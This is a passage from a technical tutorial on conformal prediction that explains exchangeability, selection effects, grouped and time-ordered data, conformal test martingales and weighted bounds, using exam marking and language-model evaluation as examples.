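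For a prediction of 72.0, a mark of 80 has an error of 8. Four of the 19 calibration errors are at least as large, so its p-value is 5/20, or 25%. A mark of 82 has a p-value of 15% and is in the 90% set, but a mark of 83 has a p-value of exactly 10% and is excluded. This agrees with the range from 61.5 to 82.5. In general, p(y) ≤ α exactly when at least (n + 1)(1 − α) calibration scores are below s(x, y). Since the number of such scores is an integer, this means that at least k of them are below s(x, y), where k is the rank of the threshold q, or equivalently that s(x, y) > q.

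Tibshirani and colleagues take the hypothesis being tested to be that all n + 1 examples are exchangeable once y is filled in. Authors often describe it instead as "the new output equals y", but exchangeability fits the standard theory of testing better because it concerns a distribution. A permutation test of this hypothesis reorders the examples in every possible way and finds the share of orderings in which the last example's score is at least as large as the one observed. With 20 examples there are about 2.4 quintillion orderings, but the result depends only on which example comes last. Each example comes last equally often, so 20 comparisons are enough.

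The p-values give the sets for all error rates at once, but the ordinary guarantee holds only for an error rate chosen before seeing them. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla describe a case it doesn't cover, in which an analyst with a two-class problem finds that most 95% sets contain both classes and switches to 80%.

For independent draws, the analyst can change the error rate after looking at the prediction sets by using a lower bound on the coverage of {y : s(x, y) ≤ t} that holds for every t simultaneously, with confidence 1 − δ. In its simplest form, the bound is the share of calibration scores at or below t minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this subtracts 4.3 percentage points, so claiming 90% coverage requires a threshold that covers 94.3% of the calibration scores.

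### Why every such method is conformal

For any method of producing prediction sets that has coverage of at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution and doesn't depend on the order of the known examples, there is a score function with which full conformal prediction returns exactly the same sets. This universality theorem appeared in a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

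Given any list of n + 1 examples, we hold out each one in turn and apply the method to the other n, together with the held-out input. The held-out example scores 0 if the resulting set contains its output and 1 if it doesn't. If we then shuffle the list at random, every order is equally likely, so the shuffled examples are exchangeable and the method's guarantee applies to them. The last example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability of missing its output is the share of examples that score 1. The guarantee limits this probability to α, so the share is also at most α. With 20 examples and an error rate of 10%, the method can miss at most two.

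Next, we run full conformal prediction with this score, adding the new input and a candidate y to the n known examples. At least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the n + 1 scores are 0, so the threshold is also 0. Full conformal prediction therefore includes y exactly when the new pair's score is 0, which is when the original method includes it.

Both ends of the interval of signed errors from −14.0 to 5.1 move with the calibration data, so no fixed score with a single threshold can reproduce it. Full conformal prediction can reproduce it by ranking all 20 signed errors and scoring each by how far its rank is from the middle. The lowest and highest ranks have the largest score, and the threshold is the score of the ranks next to them, so the method rejects only marks whose error would be the lowest or highest of the 20.

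Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that anyone dissatisfied with conformal prediction should look for a better score instead of a different order-independent method. This is correct but of limited help, because the proof builds the score from the other method, so one would have to invent that method first. The theorem also concerns full conformal prediction, of which split conformal prediction is a special case.

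The condition about order excludes some valid methods, such as those that weight calibration examples unequally. Tibshirani and colleagues remove the condition by letting the score depend on the order of the examples. The test must then go through all (n + 1)! orderings, since the shortcut of n + 1 comparisons no longer works. Every method with the guarantee is conformal in this wider sense.

The guarantee must hold for every exchangeable distribution, though, not only for independent draws. The proof relies on shuffling a fixed list, and shuffled examples are exchangeable but not independent. A counterexample adapted from Tibshirani and colleagues uses two coin tosses. The method predicts that the second toss will match the first. If the tosses are independent and heads has probability p, the method is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%, so its 50% guarantee holds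 for every coin. But if the tosses are always one head and one tail in random order, they are still exchangeable, and the method is wrong every time.

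## What exchangeability requires

The coverage guarantee makes one assumption about the data: the calibration examples and the new case must be exchangeable. Formally, random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if, for every permutation π of the numbers 1 to m,

(Z_π(1), …, Z_π(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ).

In the marking example, each Z is an answer together with the expert's mark, and m is 20. Shafer and Vovk explain the definition with a bag of tiles. One person writes each example on a tile, puts the tiles in a bag and shakes it. A second person sees the tiles but not their original order. The examples are exchangeable if, given the tiles, every order is equally likely.

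### Why this is weaker than independence

Statisticians more often assume that examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Such examples are exchangeable, because their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities under that distribution, and reordering the examples doesn't change the product. But exchangeable examples can also depend on each other.

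Suppose the teacher draws 20 answers at random from a pile of 200, without putting any back. If the pile has only one blank answer and it comes up first, none of the other 19 can be blank, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the same 20 answers was equally likely. The same is true of questions that an evaluator picks at random from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models.

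Examples can also share a random effect. Suppose the expert is more generous in some weeks than others and adds the same random amount Z, which may be negative, to every mark in a given week. All 20 marks then tend to be high or low together. Kuchibhotla proves that they are exchangeable if the marks without Z are independent draws with a common distribution function F. For a fixed Z, the joint probability is a product, and averaging over Z gives

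P(W₁ ≤ w₁, …, Wₘ ≤ wₘ) = E[F(w₁ − Z) × … × F(wₘ − Z)],

where W₁, …, Wₘ are the marks the expert gives. Reordering the marks only reorders the factors. The argument needs the same Z for all 20 answers. If the expert marked the calibration answers this week and will mark the new one next week, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, but that alone is not enough. The temperatures on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may have the same distribution, yet Monday's is usually closer to Tuesday's than to Wednesday's, so reordering them changes their joint distribution.

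The shared random effect is the general case for infinite sequences. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew independently from it. This can fail for finite sequences. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, two coin tosses differ 80% of the time, both land heads 10% of the time, and both land tails 10% of the time. They are exchangeable, but no random choice of coin can produce them, because two independent tosses of any coin differ at most half of the time.

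### Scores, examples and order

The rank argument uses only the n calibration scores and the new score, so once the score function is fixed, only these scores need to be exchangeable. If the examples are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same function produces all of them. The scores can also be exchangeable when the examples are not. For example, next year's answers may be longer than this year's, but coverage stays the same if the model's errors are distributed in the same way.

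Full conformal prediction usually requires the fitting procedure to be symmetric, meaning that it ignores the order of the examples. Tibshirani and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that validity requires only exchangeable data, and that symmetry just avoids the computation of going through all (n + 1)! orderings.

Sampling M orderings at random also avoids the full count. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the p-value as (1 + K)/(1 + M), where K is the number of sampled orderings with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. The added 1 in the numerator stands for the actual ordering. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which would overstate the evidence. Each sampled ordering may still need a new fit for every candidate output. Split-conformal prediction doesn't require counting orderings or refitting for each candidate, because its score function is fixed and doesn't depend on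 the order of the calibration data.

### The training set

The training set can come from a different distribution. A model fitted on history exams may predict chemistry marks badly, but it will do so for both the calibration answers and the new answer. The prediction sets will be large, but their coverage will still be at least 90%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues require the n calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable conditional on the training set, so the training set must not contain information that distinguishes the new example from the calibration examples. The condition holds if the training set is independent of these n + 1 examples and they are exchangeable. It also holds if all the examples, including those for training, are exchangeable together, as when someone splits one pool of data at random.

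The condition mentions the training set because it isn't enough for the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable on their own. Suppose the training set is a copy of the 19 calibration answers. Those 19 and the new answer are still exchangeable if we ignore the training set, but once we know it, we can identify the new answer as the only one it doesn't contain. The model was trained on the other 19, so its errors on them are too small and coverage falls below the target.

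Exchangeability can easily fail in model evaluation. If benchmark questions and their answers are on the web, a language model may have learned them in training. An evaluator who calibrates on those questions and then applies the threshold to newly written ones will get sets that are too small. The evaluator can avoid this by calibrating on questions the model is no more likely to have seen than the new ones, for example by writing both sets of questions after the training data were collected.

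### Using the calibration data twice

Setting the threshold from the training data is the simplest violation of exchangeability. It usually lowers coverage. Using a held-out calibration set or full conformal prediction avoids this problem.

A less obvious version is to tune something on the calibration set. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model to predict the expert's marks and tries ten prompts. The evaluator calibrates each prompt on the same 19 answers at a 5% error rate and keeps the one with the smallest threshold. To see the effect of this choice alone, assume that the prompts are equally good and that their errors are independent of each other. The smallest threshold is then also the one with the lowest coverage. Each threshold is the largest of 19 errors, so its coverage has a Beta(19, 1) distribution, and the lowest of ten such coverages has an expected value of

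(19/20) × (38/39) × … × (190/191) ≈ 0.859.

The evaluator asked for 95% coverage but gets about 86%. Real prompts tend to produce similar errors on the same answers, so the loss of coverage would usually be smaller.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, attribute the problem to a loss of symmetry, because the choice of model depends on the calibration examples but not on the new one. They also quote Yang and Kuchibhotla's lower bound on coverage after selection, which assumes that the examples are independent draws. For ten models and a 90% target, the bound is about 85% with 1,000 calibration examples and 75% with 100. It is pessimistic, since the average coverage with 1,000 examples and ten equally good, unrelated models would be about 88.5%. The bound falls slowly as the number of models increases, but with very many models it is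 too low to be useful.

The simplest fix is to split the calibration set, using one part to choose the model and the other to compute the threshold. This leaves fewer examples for each step. Raising the target coverage to offset the bound also works, but Liang and colleagues found that it often gave extremely wide sets.

Their own method uses all the data for both steps. For every candidate output, it adds the new case to the calibration set and selects the model on all n + 1 examples, which restores the symmetry. This is full conformal prediction with model selection in place of model fitting, so no model needs refitting. When the score is the absolute error, the prediction set is easy to compute. It consists of intervals around the predictions of the best model and of any others whose performance was close enough to the best. Every interval has the best model's threshold as its half-width.

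Suppose the winning model has a threshold of 10.5, the 18th smallest of its 19 errors, and predicts 72.0. A second model has a threshold of 10.9, but its 17th smallest error is only 10.1. A small error on the new answer could have made it the winner, so it counts as a competitor. If it predicts 75.0, the combined set runs from 61.5 to 85.5 instead of 61.5 to 82.5. If both models made the same prediction, the correction would not widen the set.

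### Picking the smallest set for each case

Calibrating several methods and reporting whichever gives the smallest set for each case can lower coverage much more than choosing one model for all cases. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. For each new case, one of ten methods, chosen at random, returns the empty set, and the other nine return the set of all possible outputs. Each method has 90% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty and so never contains the true output.

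The example is contrived, but the same problem arises with independent methods. If each of ten methods independently has a 10% chance of returning the empty set and otherwise returns the set of all outputs, the smallest set covers the true output with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Users can always choose freely among K methods if each method's error rate is the target rate divided by K. With ten methods at 99% coverage, for example, the chosen set has at least 90% coverage. Hegazy and colleagues suggest a compromise that makes the choice partly random. Suppose the selection rule may depend on the sizes of the sets but may give no method a probability above 2/K. The chance of choosing a particular method and having its set miss is then at most 2/K times that method's error rate. Summed over the K methods, this is at most twice the error rate of a single method. With ten methods at 95%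 coverage, the user can pick at random from the five smallest sets and still have at least 90% coverage.

### Time order

The coverage guarantee applies to future cases only if they are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Suppose an evaluator calibrates an AI judge (a model that grades other models' answers) on answers collected last year, then uses it on answers from newer models. If the new answers are harder to grade, coverage falls. If they are easier, coverage rises and the prediction sets are larger than necessary. Coverage falls more often than it rises, because models are usually fitted to past cases and their errors grow as cases become less familiar.

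Exchangeability can fail even if the distribution of the data stays the same over time. In weather forecasting, a large error today often makes a large error tomorrow more likely. With a long enough calibration period, average coverage may stay close to its target, but the misses will cluster.

When the data follow a trend over time, shuffling the calibration examples doesn't help, because the threshold doesn't depend on their order and the new case still comes later than all of them. A better approach is to model the trend, so that the remaining errors no longer depend on time, or to calibrate on cases recent enough that little has changed. Both replace the original assumption with one that may be easier to defend. Some online methods aim for a different guarantee, which Hegazy and colleagues state for data that may change arbitrarily. It requires that, in the long run, at least a fraction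 1 − α of the prediction sets contain the true output. With α = 0.1, this doesn't give a 90% probability of coverage for any particular case.

### Several examples from one source

Benchmark questions often come in groups. Suppose an evaluator calibrates on 100 questions, 20 from each of five documents, and the next question comes from a sixth document. Questions about the same document tend to be similarly hard, so the new question is not exchangeable with the 100 calibration questions.

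In the extreme case, all questions about a document have the same score, so the 100 calibration scores contain only five different values, one per document. At a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the largest of the five values. A sixth document's score is equally likely to have any of six ranks, so coverage is 5/6, or about 83%. With many documents, average coverage is only slightly below the target, but coverage still varies much more from one calibration set to another than it would with the same number of independent questions. If most calibration questions come from a few easy documents, coverage for a typical new document may also be well below the target.

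Whether these same questions are exchangeable with new cases depends on which new cases the evaluator wants to cover. If the evaluator shuffles 101 questions from the five documents and holds one out, the ordinary guarantee applies to the held-out question.

For a new document, the appropriate assumption is hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the documents are exchangeable and so are the questions within each document. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method for this setting that gives each calibration group (here, each document) the same total weight regardless of its size. Another method is to keep one randomly chosen question per document and run the usual procedure. With either method, a finite threshold at a 10% error rate requires at least nine calibration documents, just as it requires at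 least nine calibration examples when the examples are independent.

Sometimes the evaluator already has a few graded questions from the new document. Adding them to the calibration data as another group can break the symmetry among groups, because the evaluator chose how many to grade, while the other documents' sizes arose differently. Mallick and colleagues restore the symmetry by picking a calibration group at random, removing it from the calibration data, and assigning its size to the new group. They treat the new group's remaining questions as not yet seen.

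### Choosing which new cases to report

Suppose half of the answers are short and half are long, and the prediction sets contain the true mark for every short answer but for only 80% of long ones. Overall coverage is then 90%. If the teacher reports sets only for the long answers, their coverage is 80%. Reporting only the short answers would raise it to 100%. People often ask for a prediction set when a case looks difficult or surprising, so coverage among the cases they report tends to be lower than overall coverage.

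Applying the same selection to the calibration set fixes this. If the rule is fixed in advance and depends only on the input, the teacher can discard the short calibration answers and compute the threshold from the long ones, which are exchangeable with a selected new answer. This is harder if the rule compares new cases with each other, for example by reporting the ten answers with the highest predicted marks. Calibration answers aren't in that ranking, so it is unclear which of them should count as selected. A fixed cut-off, such as a predicted mark above 80, avoids this problem.

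### Outputs that respond to predictions

Predictions can change the outputs once people act on them. If pupils learn that the model predicts higher marks for longer answers, they may start padding theirs. The expert gives no extra marks for padding, so the model's predictions become too high and coverage falls. Coverage can also rise, if the expert sees the predicted mark first and is drawn towards it. The errors then shrink, but only because the recorded mark is no longer an independent judgement.

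Collecting calibration data under the conditions in which the predictions will be used can restore exchangeability. The teacher would calibrate on answers from pupils who already know about the model, and the expert would mark all answers without seeing its predictions. If a new threshold changes behaviour again, the teacher has to recalibrate, and this process may not converge.

A similar problem arises when the model keeps changing. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that adapt to incoming data while a test monitors them using their own scores. The score function then changes too, so later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones even if the incoming cases haven't changed. Freezing the model and the score function between calibrations removes this cause.

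### Testing for exchangeability

Past data can provide evidence against exchangeability. Suppose the teacher has 19 errors from last year and three from this year, and all three are larger than any of the 19. If the 22 errors are exchangeable, the three new ones are equally likely to occupy any three of the 22 ranks. There are 1,540 possibilities, so the probability that they take the top three is about 0.06%, which is low enough to give the teacher good reason to recalibrate.

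This is again a permutation test. The analyst must choose the statistic in advance, and that choice determines what the test can detect. Comparing the two years' average errors will miss a change that makes some errors larger and others smaller, while comparing the whole distributions might detect it.

A sequential version of the test handles cases that arrive one at a time. Once a case's true output is known, the tester computes its conformal p-value among all the cases so far, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed AI systems, describes the test as a bet against exchangeability. A bettor starts with one dollar and makes fair bets on each p-value. The bettor's wealth is called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals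 its current value.

For example, the bettor might multiply the wealth by 1.5 whenever the p-value is below 0.5 (an unusually large score) and halve it otherwise. Twelve such p-values in a row would turn one dollar into about 130. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at 100 dollars, without adjusting for the number of checks.

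The test is possible only if the bettor discards information and looks just at the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that a martingale that uses the full data sequence is almost surely constant under exchangeability, so it can never accumulate evidence.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that tests of this kind can take a long time to detect a change. One reason is that the wealth can shrink before the change, as it does with the simple bet above. After 100 ordinary cases, half of them wins, the wealth is 0.75⁵⁰ dollars, less than a millionth of a dollar. It would then take 47 wins in a row to reach 100 dollars. More careful bets lose less before a change.

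A test that finds no violation of exchangeability does not establish that it holds. The test may have too little data, and it can't include the next case, whose output is unknown. It also can't rule out a shared effect that was constant across the data tested. If the expert was generous all week, that week's marks may look exchangeable with one another, even though next week's marks will be lower.

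Tests based on conformal p-values cannot detect some changes, however much data there is. Exchangeability implies uniform p-values, but the converse is false. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a change that the test misses even when its score uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) describes a general way this can happen. A martingale based on a fixed score cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of that score unchanged. In the paper's demonstration, the test did not detect a switch from handwritten digits to letters that had been adjusted so that their scores matched those of the digits.

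If the examples are independent draws before and after the change, and the test uses the same score as the prediction sets, a shift that leaves the score's distribution unchanged also leaves average coverage unchanged. It can still make the sets much larger, or move the misses from one group of cases to another. If the test uses a different score, such as one computed from the inputs alone because true outputs are hard to obtain, coverage can fall without the test detecting the change.

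A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm even when coverage hasn't fallen, because a shift to easier cases violates exchangeability just as clearly as a shift to harder ones. The tester therefore also has to check whether the scores rose or fell.

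## Coverage when the data are not exchangeable

An evaluator calibrates a language model's prediction sets on a large collection of questions, 80% of them easy and 20% hard. With the resulting threshold, the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Users then ask the model an even mix of easy and hard questions. Coverage falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the difficulty of each kind of question have not changed.

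The loss in coverage depends on how much the mix of questions changes and how much coverage differs between the two kinds. The share of hard questions rose by 30 percentage points, and their coverage is 25 points lower, so the loss is 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points. If the threshold had covered 90% of both kinds, the change in mix would not have reduced coverage.

### A bound on the loss

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the loss of coverage that holds for any data. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

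Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole list of n + 1 scores and its distribution after the ith calibration score and the new score swap places. Then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

The proof adapts the rank argument. A position in the list is extreme if its score is above the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of all n + 1 scores. At most a fraction α of the positions can be extreme, and the prediction set misses the true output exactly when the last position is extreme. Swapping the last score with the ith moves the last score to position i, so the probability of a miss equals the probability that position i is extreme in the swapped list. This probability differs by at most dᵢ from the probability that position i is extreme in the original list. Averaging over all n + 1 positions shows that the error rate is at most α plus the average of the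 dᵢ. If the scores are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the error rate is at most α, as in the ordinary guarantee.

In the example, the probability that the calibration question is easy and the new one is hard is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. After a swap, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. No other event's probability changes by more, so the distance between the original and swapped questions is 0.30. The bound therefore guarantees only about 60% coverage, while the actual coverage is 82.5%. The distance between the scores can be smaller, because easy and hard questions often get similar scores. It lies between 0.075 and 0.30, depending on how much the scores of easy and hard questions overlap.

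The bound can also be small for data that are clearly not exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability alternates between two close values, say 51% and 49%. With enough data, anyone could distinguish this sequence from an exchangeable one, yet coverage falls by at most four percentage points.

The bound can rarely be calculated in practice. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that the distances depend on the true outputs of the new cases, which are not yet known. An evaluator who had many of those outputs could recalibrate on them instead. The bound is more useful as a guide to which calibration examples to trust. It is also additive, which matters at low error rates. If the target is 1% and the bound allows a loss of two percentage points, the true error rate could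 be three times the target.

### Weights for a known change in inputs

Most repairs give some calibration examples more weight than others. Let wᵢ be the weight of the ith calibration example and w₀ the weight of the new case, and divide each by the total:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w₀).

The weighted threshold q is the smallest calibration score for which the weights w̃ᵢ of all calibration scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights of all the calibration scores add up to less than 1 − α, q is infinite. With equal weights, q is the ordinary threshold.

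Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of outputs for each input stays the same. The correct weight is then the likelihood ratio, which is the probability (or density) of an input among the new cases divided by its probability (or density) among the calibration cases. In the example, this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy question and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one.

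With 100 calibration questions, 80 easy and 20 hard, the weights add up to 100. The old threshold covers 76 easy questions and 14 hard ones, with a total weight of 76 × 0.625 + 14 × 2.5 = 82.5, which matches the coverage at the new mix. If the new question is hard, the total including its own weight is 102.5, and the threshold has to cover 90% of that, or 92.25, so it must rise until it covers, for example, four more hard questions.

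Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Here it is 64, so the 100 questions are about as informative as 64 drawn from the new mix. If the new case resembles almost nothing in the calibration set, its own weight can exceed a fraction α of the total weight, which makes the threshold infinite.

The method restores the full guarantee, but the analyst has to know the likelihood ratio. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, state that wrong weights reduce coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the weights, once the weights are scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution. An evaluator who expects 40% hard questions when the true share is 50% would use weights of 0.75 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones. The average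 error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points.

For text, the ratio is very hard to estimate because almost every prompt is unique. Lin and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and use its odds to estimate the ratio. To avoid infinite thresholds, they replace the new case's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. The method requires a batch of new prompts but not their answers. The guarantee is only approximate, since it again includes total variation distances that nobody can measure.

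An evaluator who doesn't know the new mix can calibrate on easy and hard questions separately and use the larger of the two thresholds for every question. Coverage is then at least 90% for each kind, and so for any mix, but the sets for easy questions are larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a case comes from. Its strongest guarantee requires the classifier to be multicalibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities are accurate within many overlapping groups of cases. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, both this method and the ordinary one came close to their target on average, but the ordinary method's results varied more between mixes.

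### Fixed weights for recent or similar examples

Often the analyst knows only that recent examples are more relevant than old ones. Barber and colleagues let the analyst fix weights between 0 and 1 in advance, with a weight of 1 for the new case. The bound then becomes

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ),

so examples that are unlike the new case do little harm if their weights are low. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds whatever the weights. Likelihood-ratio weights have no such safety net: if there was no shift after all, wrong weights can still lower coverage.

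For data in time order, a natural choice is to multiply the weight by a constant ρ, such as 0.99, for each step into the past. If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and the examples are independent, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 50 percentage points after 69 steps, 10 after 230 and one after 459. If the distribution drifts gradually, so that the total variation distance from the new case grows by at most ε per step into the past, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is two percentage points when ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001.

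A smaller ρ discounts old data faster but leaves less to calibrate on. With ρ = 0.99, the weights always sum to less than 100, however long the series, so the new case, whose weight is 1, always has more than 1% of the total. The threshold is therefore always infinite for a target error rate of 1% or lower.

Barber and colleagues tested these weights on simulated series of 2,000 examples, in which the output was a linear function of four inputs plus random noise. In one setting the function never changed, in another it changed abruptly after 500 and 1,500 examples, and in a third it drifted steadily. From the 100th example onwards, they predicted each new output from all earlier examples, using half of these to fit the model and half to calibrate. The target coverage was 90%, and they averaged the results over 200 repetitions. The table gives coverage, with the average interval width in brackets.

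| Method | No change | Two abrupt changes | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 90.2% (3.34) | 83.6% (6.04) | 83.9% (3.76) |
| Weighted threshold | 91.5% (3.51) | 89.3% (7.09) | 89.6% (4.43) |
| Weighted threshold and weighted model | 91.5% (3.56) | 91.4% (4.33) | 91.4% (3.59) |

The weighted threshold recovered most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Also giving recent examples more weight when fitting the model improved the predictions, so the intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones and still had enough coverage. When nothing changed, the weights made the intervals about 5% wider.

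They also used half-hourly records of the electricity market in two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. They used the price and demand in each state to predict how much electricity passed between the two. This experiment used full conformal prediction on 3,444 morning records. Coverage was 85.2% with the ordinary method, 89.0% with a weighted threshold, and 89.3% when both the threshold and the model were weighted. The ordinary method did worst in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. After the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method's coverage was 89.9%.

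Weights can also be larger for examples that resemble the target. In a third experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 for 1,957 American counties, calibrating on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone. They gave more weight to counties whose populations had resembled the target county's in 2016. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, or 84.0% with a weighted model, still well short of 90%. Similar populations evidently did not make the counties close to exchangeable.

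### Series whose dependence fades

Some series need no weights. In *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) study series whose distribution stays the same over time and in which observations far apart are nearly independent. Many standard models of weather and financial data have this property, which mathematicians call β-mixing. Ordinary split conformal prediction then keeps its coverage up to three small penalties:

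P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − ε₁ − δ − ε₂.

Here ε₁ is a limit on the error in estimating the share of all scores below a threshold from the calibration scores, and δ is the probability of an error larger than ε₁. The last penalty, ε₂, allows for any remaining dependence between the new case and the training data. All three shrink as the calibration set grows and the gap between the training data and the new case widens. To calculate them, the analyst must know how fast the dependence fades, which usually means assuming a model of the series.

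In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) avoid the dependence by choosing different calibration data. They consider systems whose next state depends on the current state and random noise, such as a controlled machine. Many such systems settle into a stationary distribution, in which the probability of each state no longer changes. If the calibration states are independent draws from this distribution and the system also starts in it, the ordinary coverage guarantee holds for a one-step prediction at any fixed time. The analyst needs a way to produce such draws, and the guarantee doesn't apply while the system is still settling.

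Predicting several steps ahead is harder because errors build up. If the model magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor L per step, and each one-step error is at most the threshold q, the error after k steps is at most q(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). All k one-step errors stay within q with probability at least 1 − kα. To guarantee 90% coverage over ten steps with this bound, α must be 1%, and with L = 1.1 the margin of error is about 16q.

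### Grouped data

When questions come in groups, such as several about each document, each of the K calibration documents gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1) in the weighted threshold, split equally among its questions. The new document gets the remaining 1/(K + 1). This method requires the calibration documents to be exchangeable with the new one, but it doesn't need a likelihood ratio. If there are no tied scores, coverage exceeds its target by at most 2/(K + 1), according to Mallick and colleagues. With 19 documents and a 90% target, coverage could therefore be as high as 100%, and the sets may be much larger than necessary. With 199 documents, the excess is at most one percentage point.

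When a new document has a few graded questions, their own method uses half of them to adapt the predictions to the document and the other half to calibrate. It counts the scores of the document's remaining questions as infinite, which is the safe assumption. It also requires the number of questions per document to be unrelated to how hard they are. This would fail if, for example, longer documents had more and harder questions.

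### Adjusting the error rate as outcomes arrive

If the true outputs arrive soon after each prediction, the analyst can correct the threshold between predictions. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It lowers the working error rate after a set misses the true output, which enlarges the next set, and raises the rate slightly after a success. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, explain that the share of sets containing the true output approaches 1 − α for any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary.

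Useless sets can also meet this long-run target. Returning every possible output nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time achieves 90% coverage. Principato and Stoltz note that existing methods of this kind generally don't guarantee anything about the size of the sets, and they construct one that controls both coverage and size. Corrections also come only after misses, so the method can't protect the first cases after a sudden change.

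### One idea behind several methods

Barber and Tibshirani derive most of the methods above from a single procedure. The analyst treats part of the information about the n + 1 examples as known, always including their unordered collection, and assumes a probability distribution for the rest. That distribution determines the p-value of each candidate output, and the p-values give the prediction set in the usual way.

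If Shafer and Vovk's bag holds 20 tiles and the examples are exchangeable, each tile has a probability of 1/20 of being the new case. In the example of easy and hard questions, a hard tile has weight 2.5 and an easy tile has weight 0.625, so a hard tile is four times as likely to be the new case.

| Method | What the analyst sees | Probability that a given example is the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Full conformal | All examples, without their order | Equal for all |
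| Split conformal | The training set in order and the other examples without their order | Equal for all outside the training set |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | All examples, without their order | Proportional to the likelihood ratio |
| Fixed weights | The ordered list after the new case has swapped places with a randomly chosen example | The weight w̃ᵢ of its position |

One theorem bounds the error rate in all four rows by α plus the total variation distance between the true distribution and the posited one. The distance is zero for the first two methods when the data are exchangeable. For likelihood-ratio weights, it is half the average error in the weights, and for fixed weights it leads to the weighted sum of swap distances. An analyst with a different kind of partial knowledge, such as how a series was sampled, can use the same approach to design a new method. The theorem doesn't show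 whether the posited distribution is close to the true one.

### Language models under a change of topic or settings

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of a change of topic on 16 open language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen. Using multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. For every model, coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it was below the target on more than half. Their weighting method raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the ordinary method's coverage had been lowest, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Fewer pairs fell below 90% with weighting, though some still did. They list rewording of prompts among the changes still to be tested.

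Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same and only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour the leading answer. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in 12 combinations of settings. The target coverage in the main experiments was 90%.

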